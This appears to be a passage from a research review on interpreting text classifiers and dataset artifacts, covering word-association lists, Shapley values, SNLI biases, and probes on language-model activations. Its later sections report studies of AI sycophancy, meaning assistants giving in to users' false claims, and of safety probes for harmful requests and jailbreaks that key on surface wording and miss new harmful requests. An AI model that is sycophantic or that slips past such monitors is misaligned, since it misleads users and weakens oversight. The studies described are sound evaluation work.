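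Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a linear model can give a large weight to an input that contains none of the signal. In one example, the first sensor records the signal plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the sensors get weights of equal size, 1 and −1. In another example, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

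Their remedy replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains. For the model in the table, the covariance is 1 for "great" and exactly 0 for "advert". The class counts likewise show an association for "great" and none for "advert". But deleting "advert" from a review containing both words would raise the model's probability from 50% to 98%. The weight of −4 correctly predicts this rise, which can't be inferred from the covariance.

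Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose that an explanation should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. A training-label list that includes only significant words should nearly always meet this standard, whatever the model does, whereas the weights of an accurate linear model can fail it. The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to learn about a disease from a model that predicts it. In one of the paper's examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model uses age only to correct for how normal blood pressure varies with age. A doctor who took the weight on age as evidence that age is linked to the disease would be wrong.

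The same paper questions what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In its simplest example, the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor, because any change in the suppressor also changes the other feature and the two effects cancel. This objection is weaker for texts, because an editor can delete "advert" without changing "great" and check whether the output changes.

### Negation

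Now suppose there are 400 reviews: 100 positive ones that say "good", 100 negative ones that say "not good", 100 negative ones that say "bad", and 100 positive ones that say "not bad". Each of the three words appears in 100 reviews of each class, so none of them is associated with a class. A list of single words based on the training labels would be empty, even though the text of each review determines its label.

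No linear model with single words as features can learn the rule either. It would have to score "good" and "not bad" above zero, and "not good" and "bad" below zero. This is impossible because the two pairs of scores have the same sum, the weights of the three words plus twice the constant. A neural network that uses combinations of words could classify all 400 correctly. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes the general problem, in which two variables that are useless by themselves separate the classes together.

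Counting bigrams reveals the rule, because "not good" occurs only in negative reviews and "not bad" only in positive ones, but it still doesn't reproduce a model's weights. A linear model with words and bigrams could use weights of 2 for "good", −2 for "bad", −4 for "not good" and 4 for "not bad". "Good" would score zero on the list, but the model needs the word's weight to classify the 100 reviews that contain only that word.

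Bigrams also miss negation at a distance. In "not a particularly good film", no bigram contains both "not" and "good". Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple treatment that adds the prefix NOT_ to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so this phrase would contain NOT_good. They report that it works quite well in practice. It would fail on "I can't say, even now, that it was good", because the first comma comes before "good". If the person making the list adds the prefixes but the classifier's developer didn't, NOT_good is not one of the model's features.

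Another approach is to use patterns with gaps. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, train logistic regression on patterns such as "nothing" followed by a positive word, with up to two words between them. They give an example in which exact weights are still misleading. The sentence is "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", and it matches four patterns:

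| Pattern | Weight |
|---|---|
| any positive word (here "better") | 1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | 0.5 |
| "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "nothing" followed by a positive word | −0.9 |

With a constant of −0.1, the total is 0.3, a 57% probability that the sentence is positive. A ranking by weight overstates the importance of "better", which comes first in the list. The word also completes the fourth pattern, which subtracts 0.9, so its net contribution is only 0.3. "Hot sausages" contributes 0.5, and without it the total would be −0.2 and the prediction would be negative. The model also seems to process "nothing better than" incorrectly, since the phrase is high praise, and a reader who saw only "better" at the top of the list would miss this.

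### One list, many models

More generally, a training-label list doesn't depend on the model, so any two models trained on the same data have the same list, however differently they behave. The list for the 400 short reviews is the same for a neural network that classifies all of them correctly, a linear model that can't, and a broken program that labels every review positive, so readers can't tell from the list which of these it is supposed to explain.

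The models don't have to be that different. McCallum and Nigam compared the Bernoulli and multinomial versions of naive Bayes on five collections of texts, and the multinomial version made 27% fewer errors on average. In one example they give, their software replaces all numbers in news articles with a single symbol. Every article has a date, so the symbol appears in all of them and its presence doesn't help the Bernoulli model. The multinomial model can use the symbol because articles about company earnings contain many more numbers than others. A list based on how many articles contain each word would give the symbol a score of zero, which is correct only for the Bernoulli model.

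Drawing a conclusion about a model from a training-label list therefore requires an extra assumption about how training turned the data into that model. For naive Bayes, the assumption is true by definition if the list uses the model's own formula. For logistic regression on word presence, it would be enough for the words to be independent of each other within each class. Each word's correct weight would then depend only on its own counts, and a model trained with plenty of data and a light penalty would have weights close to the correct ones. Guyon and Elisseeff make a similar point about choosing a model's inputs by ranking features one at a time. The ranking doesn't depend on the model that will use the features, but it can be optimal for a particular model under certain independence assumptions.

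Real texts don't meet this condition, and neither do the three examples. "Hong" always comes with "Kong", "advert" always comes with "great" in the negative reviews, and "not" always comes with "bad" in the positive ones. The effect in a real collection depends on how strong such links are among the words at the top of the list.

For a neural network, even independence would not be enough. A neural network usually has no weight that belongs to one word in every context, and many networks have learned from other texts before they are trained on the labelled ones. We would have to assume that the network relies on individual words roughly in proportion to their association scores, and that assumption has to be tested by experiment on the particular network.

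### True to the model or true to the data

People disagree in a similar way about Shapley values, a popular method of dividing a prediction among its features. The method starts from the model's average output, reveals the features of one case in some order, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Calculating it requires an assumption about the features that are still hidden at each step.

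Chen and colleagues compare two answers. The observational approach fills in the hidden features with values that are likely given the known ones. If it knows that an article contains "Kong", it assumes that the article also contains "Hong". The interventional approach breaks this link and fills in the hidden features as if they had nothing to do with the known ones. For a linear model, an interventional Shapley value is simply the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average:

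φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

A feature with no weight always gets zero. Observational values, by contrast, spread credit among correlated features. In one of the paper's simulations, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, and each feature has an average of 0 and a value of 1 in the case being explained. If the features are independent, both approaches give credits of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features are correlated, their observational credits move toward each other, and by the paper's formula both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

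In the business articles example, the interventional approach distinguishes the three models because it credits whichever of "Hong" and "Kong" has the weight. The observational approach divides the credit equally for all three, so a reader gets no warning about the article on *King Kong*.

The researchers also tried both approaches on health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was zero, but the observational value was not, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could help detect bias, since a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developer removed. They add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations,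 can also find features that stand in for the removed one.

They conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose, and give two applications. In the first, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change to get a different answer from that bank's model. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, they trained a logistic regression to predict default. They then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average one by one, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change in the score from setting a feature to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument well but adds little independent evidence for it.

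The second application is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs, where it doesn't matter which model is used. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They then trained a lasso model and checked how many of the 40 genes each ranking recovered. The observational ranking recovered more, because the lasso often put weight on only some of the genes in a correlated group. Training an elastic net instead and using interventional values worked about as well, and took seconds, compared with six hours for the observational calculation.

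Chen and colleagues call the interventional approach "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data", and recommend the first for most explanations of AI systems. A training-label list is even less true to the model than observational Shapley values, because it doesn't use the model's outputs. For a review with both "great" and "advert", the interventional values are 2 and −2, and the observational values are 0.67 and −0.67. Both approaches show that "advert" lowers the score, but the class counts don't show this effect.

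*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) presents a method for estimating Shapley values without querying the model. Like a predicted-label list, the method uses a table of cases and the model's recorded predictions. It is a neural network trained on many artificial datasets with models whose Shapley values could be calculated. Different models can make the same predictions but have different Shapley values, so the recorded predictions can't determine a particular model's values. ExplainerPFN instead estimates an average over the kinds of data and models it was trained on. Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe this as being true to the data, and argue that it is the only coherent aim when nobody can query the model.

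Across 11 datasets, the correlations between ExplainerPFN's estimates and Shapley values calculated from the actual models, which were random forests, ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. Having a few of the model's real explanations could help a great deal. On one dataset, ExplainerPFN reached 0.40, while another method given ten of these explanations reached 0.96. ExplainerPFN's estimates also got worse as the number of features grew, which would be a serious problem for a vocabulary of thousands of words.

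The method is for people who can't run the model on altered inputs, such as loan applicants rejected by a bank's model. Most people who print a training-label list for a classifier they trained themselves don't have this limitation, because they can delete "advert" from a review and run the classifier again.

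## What audits of training data have found

Training-label lists describe datasets much better than they describe models. They have repeatedly revealed artifacts, which are links between a feature and a label that come from how people collected the data rather than from the task. The best-known artifacts are in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs whose words PMI and the z-statistic ranked very differently.

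### How workers wrote SNLI

Each pair in SNLI consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and labelling the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral is called natural language inference. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe how they collected SNLI's 570,152 pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Nearly all the premises were existing captions of photos from Flickr. About 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

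For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues collected four more judgements for each of about 57,000 pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. But checking pairs one at a time can't reveal artifacts, because words can be very unevenly distributed across the classes even when every pair has the right label.

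Gururangan and colleagues found the unevenness by ranking the words of the hypotheses by PMI, and they suggested how the workers' habits had produced it:

| Class | Some of the top words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | replacing a specific word such as "guitar" with a general one, or an exact number with "at least" |
| Neutral | tall, first, sad, favorite | adding a detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out |
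| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | negating the caption, or naming something that doesn't fit it |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably ranks high because so many of the photos show dogs. "Animals" and "outdoors" appear in the instructions' example, and Gururangan and colleagues think this primed the workers to use them. That seems likely, although they had no version of the dataset with a different example to compare.

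In SNLI, classifiers that see only the hypotheses do far better than chance. For example, contradiction would be a good guess for the hypothesis "A cat is sleeping", even though a person who saw only that sentence couldn't know whether it contradicted the premise.

Another dataset, MPE, gives some evidence that the writing task was responsible. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) calculated how the hypotheses containing each word were divided among the labels. In SNLI, the most label-specific words were heavily skewed toward one label. In MPE, which also uses Flickr captions, the division was much closer to even. MPE's hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, and people assigned the labels afterwards, so nobody was trying to write a contradiction. However, MPE is also much smaller than SNLI and gives four premises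 for each hypothesis, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing task.

### What the z-statistic added

A word that occurs 50 times in SNLI reaches the z threshold of about 5 only if two-thirds of its occurrences are in one class, compared with the third expected by chance. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. Gardner and colleagues therefore flagged many common words that a PMI ranking would miss, such as "for" and "to" for the neutral class and "there" for entailment.

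These words also match the examples in the instructions. The entailment example begins with "There are", and the neutral one ends with a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues had already noticed that workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose or cause.

Sentence length may also help explain why common words like "for" and "to" are associated with neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Longer sentences have more room for common words, so the association could appear even if no worker particularly favored these words. The z-statistic can't distinguish the effect of length from that of workers' word preferences.

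Length is an artifact that doesn't appear on any list of words. Gururangan and colleagues found another such pattern by comparing the two sentences in each pair: 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A short list is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of artifacts.

Artifacts are also harder to remove than to find. If someone deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and it would then indicate that a pair was not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across labels instead.

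Gardner and colleagues examined another remedy, having people make small changes to existing texts and relabel them. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the edits changed the answer a little less than half the time, and almost no words in the edited questions had significantly uneven counts. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and word counts in the edited reviews were about as uneven as in the originals.

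If editors leave "superb" in positive reviews that they make negative, the word becomes associated with the negative class in the edited set. Reversing only half the labels would balance it. Pooling the edited reviews with the originals would also balance it, since each "superb" would then occur once with each label, but that only works for words that the edits don't change.

### A small dataset with few flagged words

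In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied the same test to about 5,000 statements that link two events, such as "someone is hungry, so they want to eat". Experts had labelled each statement as plausible or implausible. The dataset is for evaluating models rather than training them, but artifacts still matter because a model with the same bias would get a misleadingly good score.

About 22% of the statements are plausible, so Fang and colleagues compared each label's share among statements containing a given word with its overall share, instead of with 50%. They ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences and corrected for testing a vocabulary of 3,852 words. The test flagged 83 words, or about 2%. They describe this as relatively few and conclude that the flagged words are too infrequent to affect the dataset's quality much.

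The low number is partly due to the size of the dataset, which is less than a hundredth the size of SNLI. With 3,852 words, z has to reach about 4.6 for the test to flag a word. A word that occurs 20 times reaches that if 13 of the statements are plausible. But if all 20 are implausible, z is only 2.4, because most statements in the dataset are implausible anyway. A word that occurred only in implausible statements would need about 75 occurrences to be flagged, although a classifier could start to use it well before that.

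### Football in abusive tweets

Artifacts can also come from how researchers choose existing texts. An estimated 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so researchers training a classifier usually look where abuse is more common. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared two Twitter datasets. The makers of one began with a random sample and increased the proportion of abuse. The makers of the other searched for 17 query words likely to occur alongside abuse, which brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators.

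The ten words with the highest PMI for abuse in the first dataset are all swear words, slurs or insults. In the second, they are "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Most people would immediately see a problem with the second list.

The first list is more plausible but may still contain artifacts. Two of its words are forms of a slur that some Black Americans also use in a friendly way among themselves. If the people who labelled the tweets mistook such uses for abuse, the list would reflect their mistake and still look plausible.

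Wiegand and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the second dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labeled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. They also removed 25 topic words, such as "announcer" and "football", from the dataset and retrained the classifier. These words made up only 0.2% of the vocabulary, but removing them lowered the F-measure from 80.5 to 74.7.

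These results are good evidence that the classifier had learned the topic. They don't show how much the word "football" contributed, because tweets about football contain many other sports words.

The same dataset's word list doesn't show that a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A word could be high on the list because it was one person's favorite expression. Counting each word once per tweet doesn't help when the same person wrote 1,915 of the tweets, but counting how many different authors used it would help.

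A word's frequency in scientific papers can similarly depend on a single journal. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) looks for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts. "Mitogenome" was one such word in 2016, but the paper leaves it out of one of its main comparisons because most of the uses were in one journal, *Mitochondrial DNA*.

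### Words that spread after ChatGPT

The same research identified 379 words that became markedly more common in 2024, such as "delves", "potential" and "these", and attributed the increase to AI writing tools. The abstracts were not labelled as human or AI-assisted, so publication date served as a rough substitute. Researchers could hardly have used ChatGPT before its release in November 2022.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses words associated with AI writing to estimate how many papers had AI help. It fits a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extends it to estimate how often people would have used the word without AI. By this estimate, 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" in December 2025, but 50% did.

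If β is the share of AI-assisted abstracts, q the observed frequency of the word and p its expected frequency in human writing, then:

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For "these", the calculation gives 0.17/0.67, so at least 25% of the abstracts had AI help. The true share would equal this lower bound if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word. Counting texts that contain any of a large set of marker words raises the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The method assumes that people's own word use continued its earlier trend. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that some writers may have picked up the words from AI and others may now avoid them.

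An estimate like this can be accurate across a million papers but provide little information about any one of them. If 68% of the December abstracts were AI-assisted, the same figures imply that about 79% of those containing "these" were, and about 57% of those without it. The word is a sign of AI writing, but an editor who treated it as proof would often be wrong, as would a classifier that relied on it alone.

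### Whether a listed word is a problem

Gardner and colleagues argue that in tasks meant to test language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label, because a text's meaning comes from how its words combine. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In a suitable dataset, "amazing" would therefore be equally common in both classes, and they consider any other result a spurious correlation that a model shouldn't rely on. They thus reject the distinction most readers would draw between "football" as an artifact and "superb" as a reasonable sign of a positive review. They accept that using such words makes sense if the only aim is to sort ordinary film reviews accurately.

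Gardner and colleagues' model of biased collection starts from a balanced dataset of this kind. If the collector discards a fraction r of the texts containing a word in one class, the other class's share of that word's texts rises to p = 1/(2 − r). The share reaches 1 when the collector discards all of them, and the share for "nobody" in SNLI is close to 1. They claim only that the result resembles what human bias does to a dataset, not that people really work this way.

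That is a reasonable approximation for SNLI, since workers writing contradictions did favor some words. It fits film reviews less well. In the earlier example, "superb" appears in 60 positive reviews and 4 negative ones, which would mean that someone discarded 93% of the negative reviews containing it. A much simpler explanation is that people write "superb" about films they like.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute these correlations too narrowly to bias. His example is the sentence "the pizza was amazing", in a collection where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" would usually leave the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would make it negative. The correlation for "pizza" is also much more likely to fail on new data, because it is easy to imagine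 a group of reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as an insult.

He uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can correlate with a class even if changing the word doesn't affect the label, and that changing a word can affect the label even if the word doesn't correlate with a class. As an example of the first case, suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" is then strongly associated with the positive class, although swapping the two foods never changes the sentiment.

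In the opposite case, as in the 400 short reviews with "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", no word is associated with either class, but adding or removing a negation always reverses the sentiment.

In the grammar, every word is uninformative only if the foods and negations are perfectly balanced. Real language has far more patterns to balance, so Eisenstein expects nearly every word in a real dataset to have some correlation with the label. An audit with enough texts would flag most of these words. Picking out the harmful correlations requires knowing the task, for example that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acted in the film. By that standard, "seagal" is a problem on the NLTK list and "outstanding" isn't, although the counts alone don't distinguish them.

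Negation is harder to judge. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two probabilities for a word and a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the word in a text with that label would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce that label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency. In their example, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". A reader can't tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise if "not" is blanked out, but many hypotheses that contain "not" don't contradict their premises.

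Joshi and colleagues call any word spurious if it isn't sufficient, and they admit this may include every word. They agree with Gardner and colleagues to that extent, but they conclude that a good model should ignore the director's name and use "not" together with the rest of the sentence. They report that removing a necessary feature such as negation from a model's internal representation significantly reduces its performance.

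This makes the SNLI list harder to interpret than the list of football words. "No" is on the SNLI list partly because workers found negation an easy way to write a false caption, and partly because negation does create contradictions. Even "cat" can determine the correct label. If the premise describes a dog asleep on a sofa, "A cat is sleeping" is a contradiction, and changing "cat" to "dog" makes it an entailment. A model that compares the two animals and a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "cat" appears would both use the word and label this pair correctly. If the premise described a sleeping cat instead, only the second model would still predict "contradiction".

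## Comparisons with classifiers that see only n-grams

A model that compares the animals in two sentences and a model that responds only to the word "cat" can label many of the same pairs correctly. To find out which kind they have, researchers often train an n-gram baseline, a simple classifier that receives only counts of words or short phrases, on the same labelled texts. If the baseline does about as well as the complex model, the complex model may also rely on surface wording.

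### What a match shows

If a baseline that sees only word counts matches a complex model's score, word counts are enough to get that score on that test set, but the complex model doesn't necessarily use them. If nearly all the favorable reviews in a collection contain words like "superb", and hardly any of the others do, a baseline that counts those words and a model that takes account of the whole review will both score close to 100%.

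A training-label list scores each word separately, while the baseline's accuracy measures how well the words predict the labels together. That accuracy is still information about the texts and their labels, not about the complex model. A list of the baseline's largest weights would describe the baseline exactly, but using it to explain the complex model would require evidence that the two models work alike.

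Two classifiers can have similar accuracy while making different mistakes, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that they classify text in the same way. *M-DAIGT* (Lamsiyah, Ezzini and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect AI-generated text. The news part used CNN articles and articles that language models wrote from the same headlines. On 2,000 test articles, a logistic regression that used words and bigrams got 97.15% right, and a neural network called ARBERTv2 got 95.95%.

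The n-gram model mistook 8 of the 1,000 human articles for AI writing and 49 of the 1,000 AI articles for human writing. The network misclassified 76 of the human articles but only 5 of the AI ones, so the two models must have disagreed about at least 112 articles. The accuracy figures don't show whether the models used different features or used similar features but placed the boundary between the classes differently.

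A baseline can also match a complex model because the complex model is badly suited to the task. ARBERTv2 was pretrained on Arabic text before the competition's organizers trained it on these English articles, so its lower score than word counts on news is weak evidence about neural networks in general. On academic abstracts, it scored slightly higher than the better n-gram model, at 99.75% compared with 99.65%.

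A large gap in favor of the complex model is easier to interpret. The model then probably uses information that the baseline doesn't receive or can't combine, such as word order, though it may also use individual words.

### Probes and word counts

Many recent comparisons involve probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Some developers want to use probes to detect harmful requests with little compute. Activations carry information about both the words of a text and its meaning, so an accurate probe might depend on either.

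Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on test requests from the same collections as the training data. Naive Bayes classifiers that counted n-grams scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The harmful and ordinary requests came from separate collections, which probably differed in phrasing and subject as well as harmfulness, and those differences would make the requests easier to separate by word counts.

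The match alone does not show what the probes were using, but Wang and colleagues also tested them on different data. The probes missed most harmful requests from new collections. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the sentence form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these harmless versions as harmful, but they classified most of them correctly after GPT-4o reworded them.

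These tests are much better evidence that the probes had learned a style of request than the match is. A word list could easily have missed this. "Bomb" would probably rank high for the harmful class, but the probes still flagged requests that no longer contained such words.

The probes also reacted to alarming words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

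The finding applies to the probes but may not apply to the language models whose activations they used. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on each of four collections. A probe learns whatever best separates its training texts, so if every request phrased in a certain way is harmful, it can rely on the phrasing alone. The models answered without training on those labelled collections, so they had less opportunity to learn such patterns. But these were ordinary test sets, and a model that reacted to words like "bomb" might also have done well on them.

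In a study of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, word counts came even closer to matching the probes. For *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) collected conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back. The probes classified whether the assistant then gave in. The baseline was a logistic regression on the words of the responses that gave less weight to words found in most responses.

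| Language model | Type of claim | Word baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Each score is an AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random sycophantic conversation higher than a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would get 0.5. The baseline scored 0.01 to 0.08 lower. Each test set had only about 100 conversations, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance, even though the probe scores are averages over five random splits of the data.

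Baez and colleagues accept that the Gemma probes may rely partly on surface wording. But in this task, the wording is hard to separate from the behavior. An assistant that gives in tends to write phrases like "You're absolutely correct", and one that doesn't may write "I understand you disagree". So even a probe that detected the assistant's change of position could hardly do much better than a count of such phrases.

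The same problem affects another of their results. A probe trained on Llama's responses to factual claims scored 0.91 on those claims but only 0.61 on opinions. Baez and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently. But Llama might use different words when it gives in on a fact than when it gives in on an opinion. Training the word baseline on one kind and testing it on the other would help check this. A similar drop would suggest that wording was responsible.

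*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) scores each probe only by the accuracy it adds to the best of four classifiers that see the question, or facts about it, but no activations. Some probes predict, before the language model Qwen3-1.7B has written a word, whether it will answer a factual question correctly. They added about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the variation between different parts of the data.

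The baselines did well because many of the questions are about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those mention a year. The model answered 20% of these questions correctly, compared with 47% of the others, so a classifier can predict many failures from the year alone. Probes that predicted whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer added more, with gains of 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B.

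Kazei also points out a small bias in these margins. The probe's score is the best across the model's 29 sets of activations, while the baseline's is the best of four results. The probe therefore has more chances to score well by luck, so a margin of a point or two could appear even if the activations added nothing.

Other studies have found larger gaps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), where the task is to sort questions by the kind of thinking they require, probes reached 90% accuracy and a word baseline 73%, with chance at 16.7%. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes generally did better than text classifiers at recognising the steps in a language model's written reasoning. The main exception was breaking a problem into parts, a step that models tend to introduce with stock phrases. The text classifier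 was slightly ahead there on one measure.

### Queries with misleading wording

A probe that relies on wording and a probe that relies on meaning will both do well on an ordinary test set, because wording and meaning usually indicate the same label. Determining which one a probe relies on requires texts for which the two kinds of probe would give different results.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built such a set in *Structured but Silent*. Their probes predict whether a request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or similar processing, and whether it would change something, such as by booking a flight. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight.

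On the main test set of 920 queries, the probes for four language models scored between 92.5% and 94.8%, and three text classifiers scored between 83% and 86%. Two of the text classifiers used n-grams, and the third used a numerical summary of each query produced by a separate neural network.

For the harder set, GPT-5 wrote queries whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of the three questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them. One query states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and asks how many it lists. The answer is in the query, but the title suggests that the assistant needs to look up a live inventory. On the 220 queries that passed the checks, the probes scored 58% to 62%, and the text classifiers 36% to 39%.

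If the probes had relied on the same wording as the text classifiers, the misleading phrases should have reduced both to about the same level. The probes instead scored roughly 20 points higher, which is good evidence that they also used something else. The comparisons on harmful requests and sycophancy can't support this conclusion or rule it out, because their ordinary test sets contained no such misleading phrases.

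The probes still scored 30 to 34 points lower on the new queries than on the main test set, so the wording probably affected them too, although the queries may also have been harder for other reasons. The wording didn't always mislead the text classifiers, which were right about 62% of the time on the one question each query was meant to disguise. A classifier that always followed the misleading cue would have been wrong every time. A stricter test would use queries built around the phrases with the largest weights in the text classifiers.

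Choo and colleagues didn't test whether this information affects which tools the language models choose. A probe can find information in a model's activations that doesn't affect the model's output.

Another solution is to use texts where the same alarming words occur in both classes. XSTest does this by pairing the question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest and tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier's.

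The lead was less consistent on 2,474 prompts from other collections, where it ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. In one of these collections, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. These results are still more favorable to probes than those of Wang and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the training data. XSTest includes harmless questions that contain "kill", so a probe trained on it can't separate the classes by that word alone.

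Whether probes add much also depends on the task. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared a word and bigram baseline with probes that they had trained on one language model and transferred to another without new labels. Besides the ordinary test sets, they made balanced ones in which the two classes had similar vocabularies. The scores are again AUCs:

| Task | Baseline, ordinary test | Probe, ordinary test | Baseline, matched vocabulary | Probe, matched vocabulary |
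|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.969 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Moderation | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.725 | 0.767 |

For toxicity, the probe led the baseline by about 0.05 on the ordinary test and 0.15 with matched vocabulary, so the ordinary test understated the difference. For sentiment, the probe did much better on both tests, which Lee and Kondor attribute to phrases such as "not bad" whose meaning depends on how the words combine. For jailbreaking (attempts to trick a language model into ignoring its safety rules), the baseline did better on both tests.

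Lee and Kondor also removed every test example that contained any of the baseline's 50 most predictive words. For jailbreaking, this left no positive examples, because every attempt in the test set contained at least one of these 50 words. For toxicity, the baseline fell to 0.751 and the probe rose slightly to 0.969. The baseline's fall was largely due to the test's design, which removed the words it relied on most, but the probe's score shows that it didn't depend on them.

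The gap also depends on the amount of training data. The toxicity baseline scored 0.836 on the ordinary test when trained on 500 labelled examples, and 0.904 with about 5,000. Someone who trained it on the smaller set might underestimate how much toxicity depends on vocabulary.

### The earlier dispute over hypothesis-only models

Before probes became common, researchers had a similar argument about models that receive only part of each text, such as the SNLI classifiers given hypotheses without premises. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the neural network RoBERTa with and without the premises. It classified 70% of the test pairs correctly from the hypotheses alone and 91% from both sentences, compared with about a third for guessing.

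The extra 21 points mean that the premise helped with some pairs. But the full model might still have ignored the premise whenever the hypothesis contained a strong clue, such as "nobody" or "sleeping" from the SNLI word lists.

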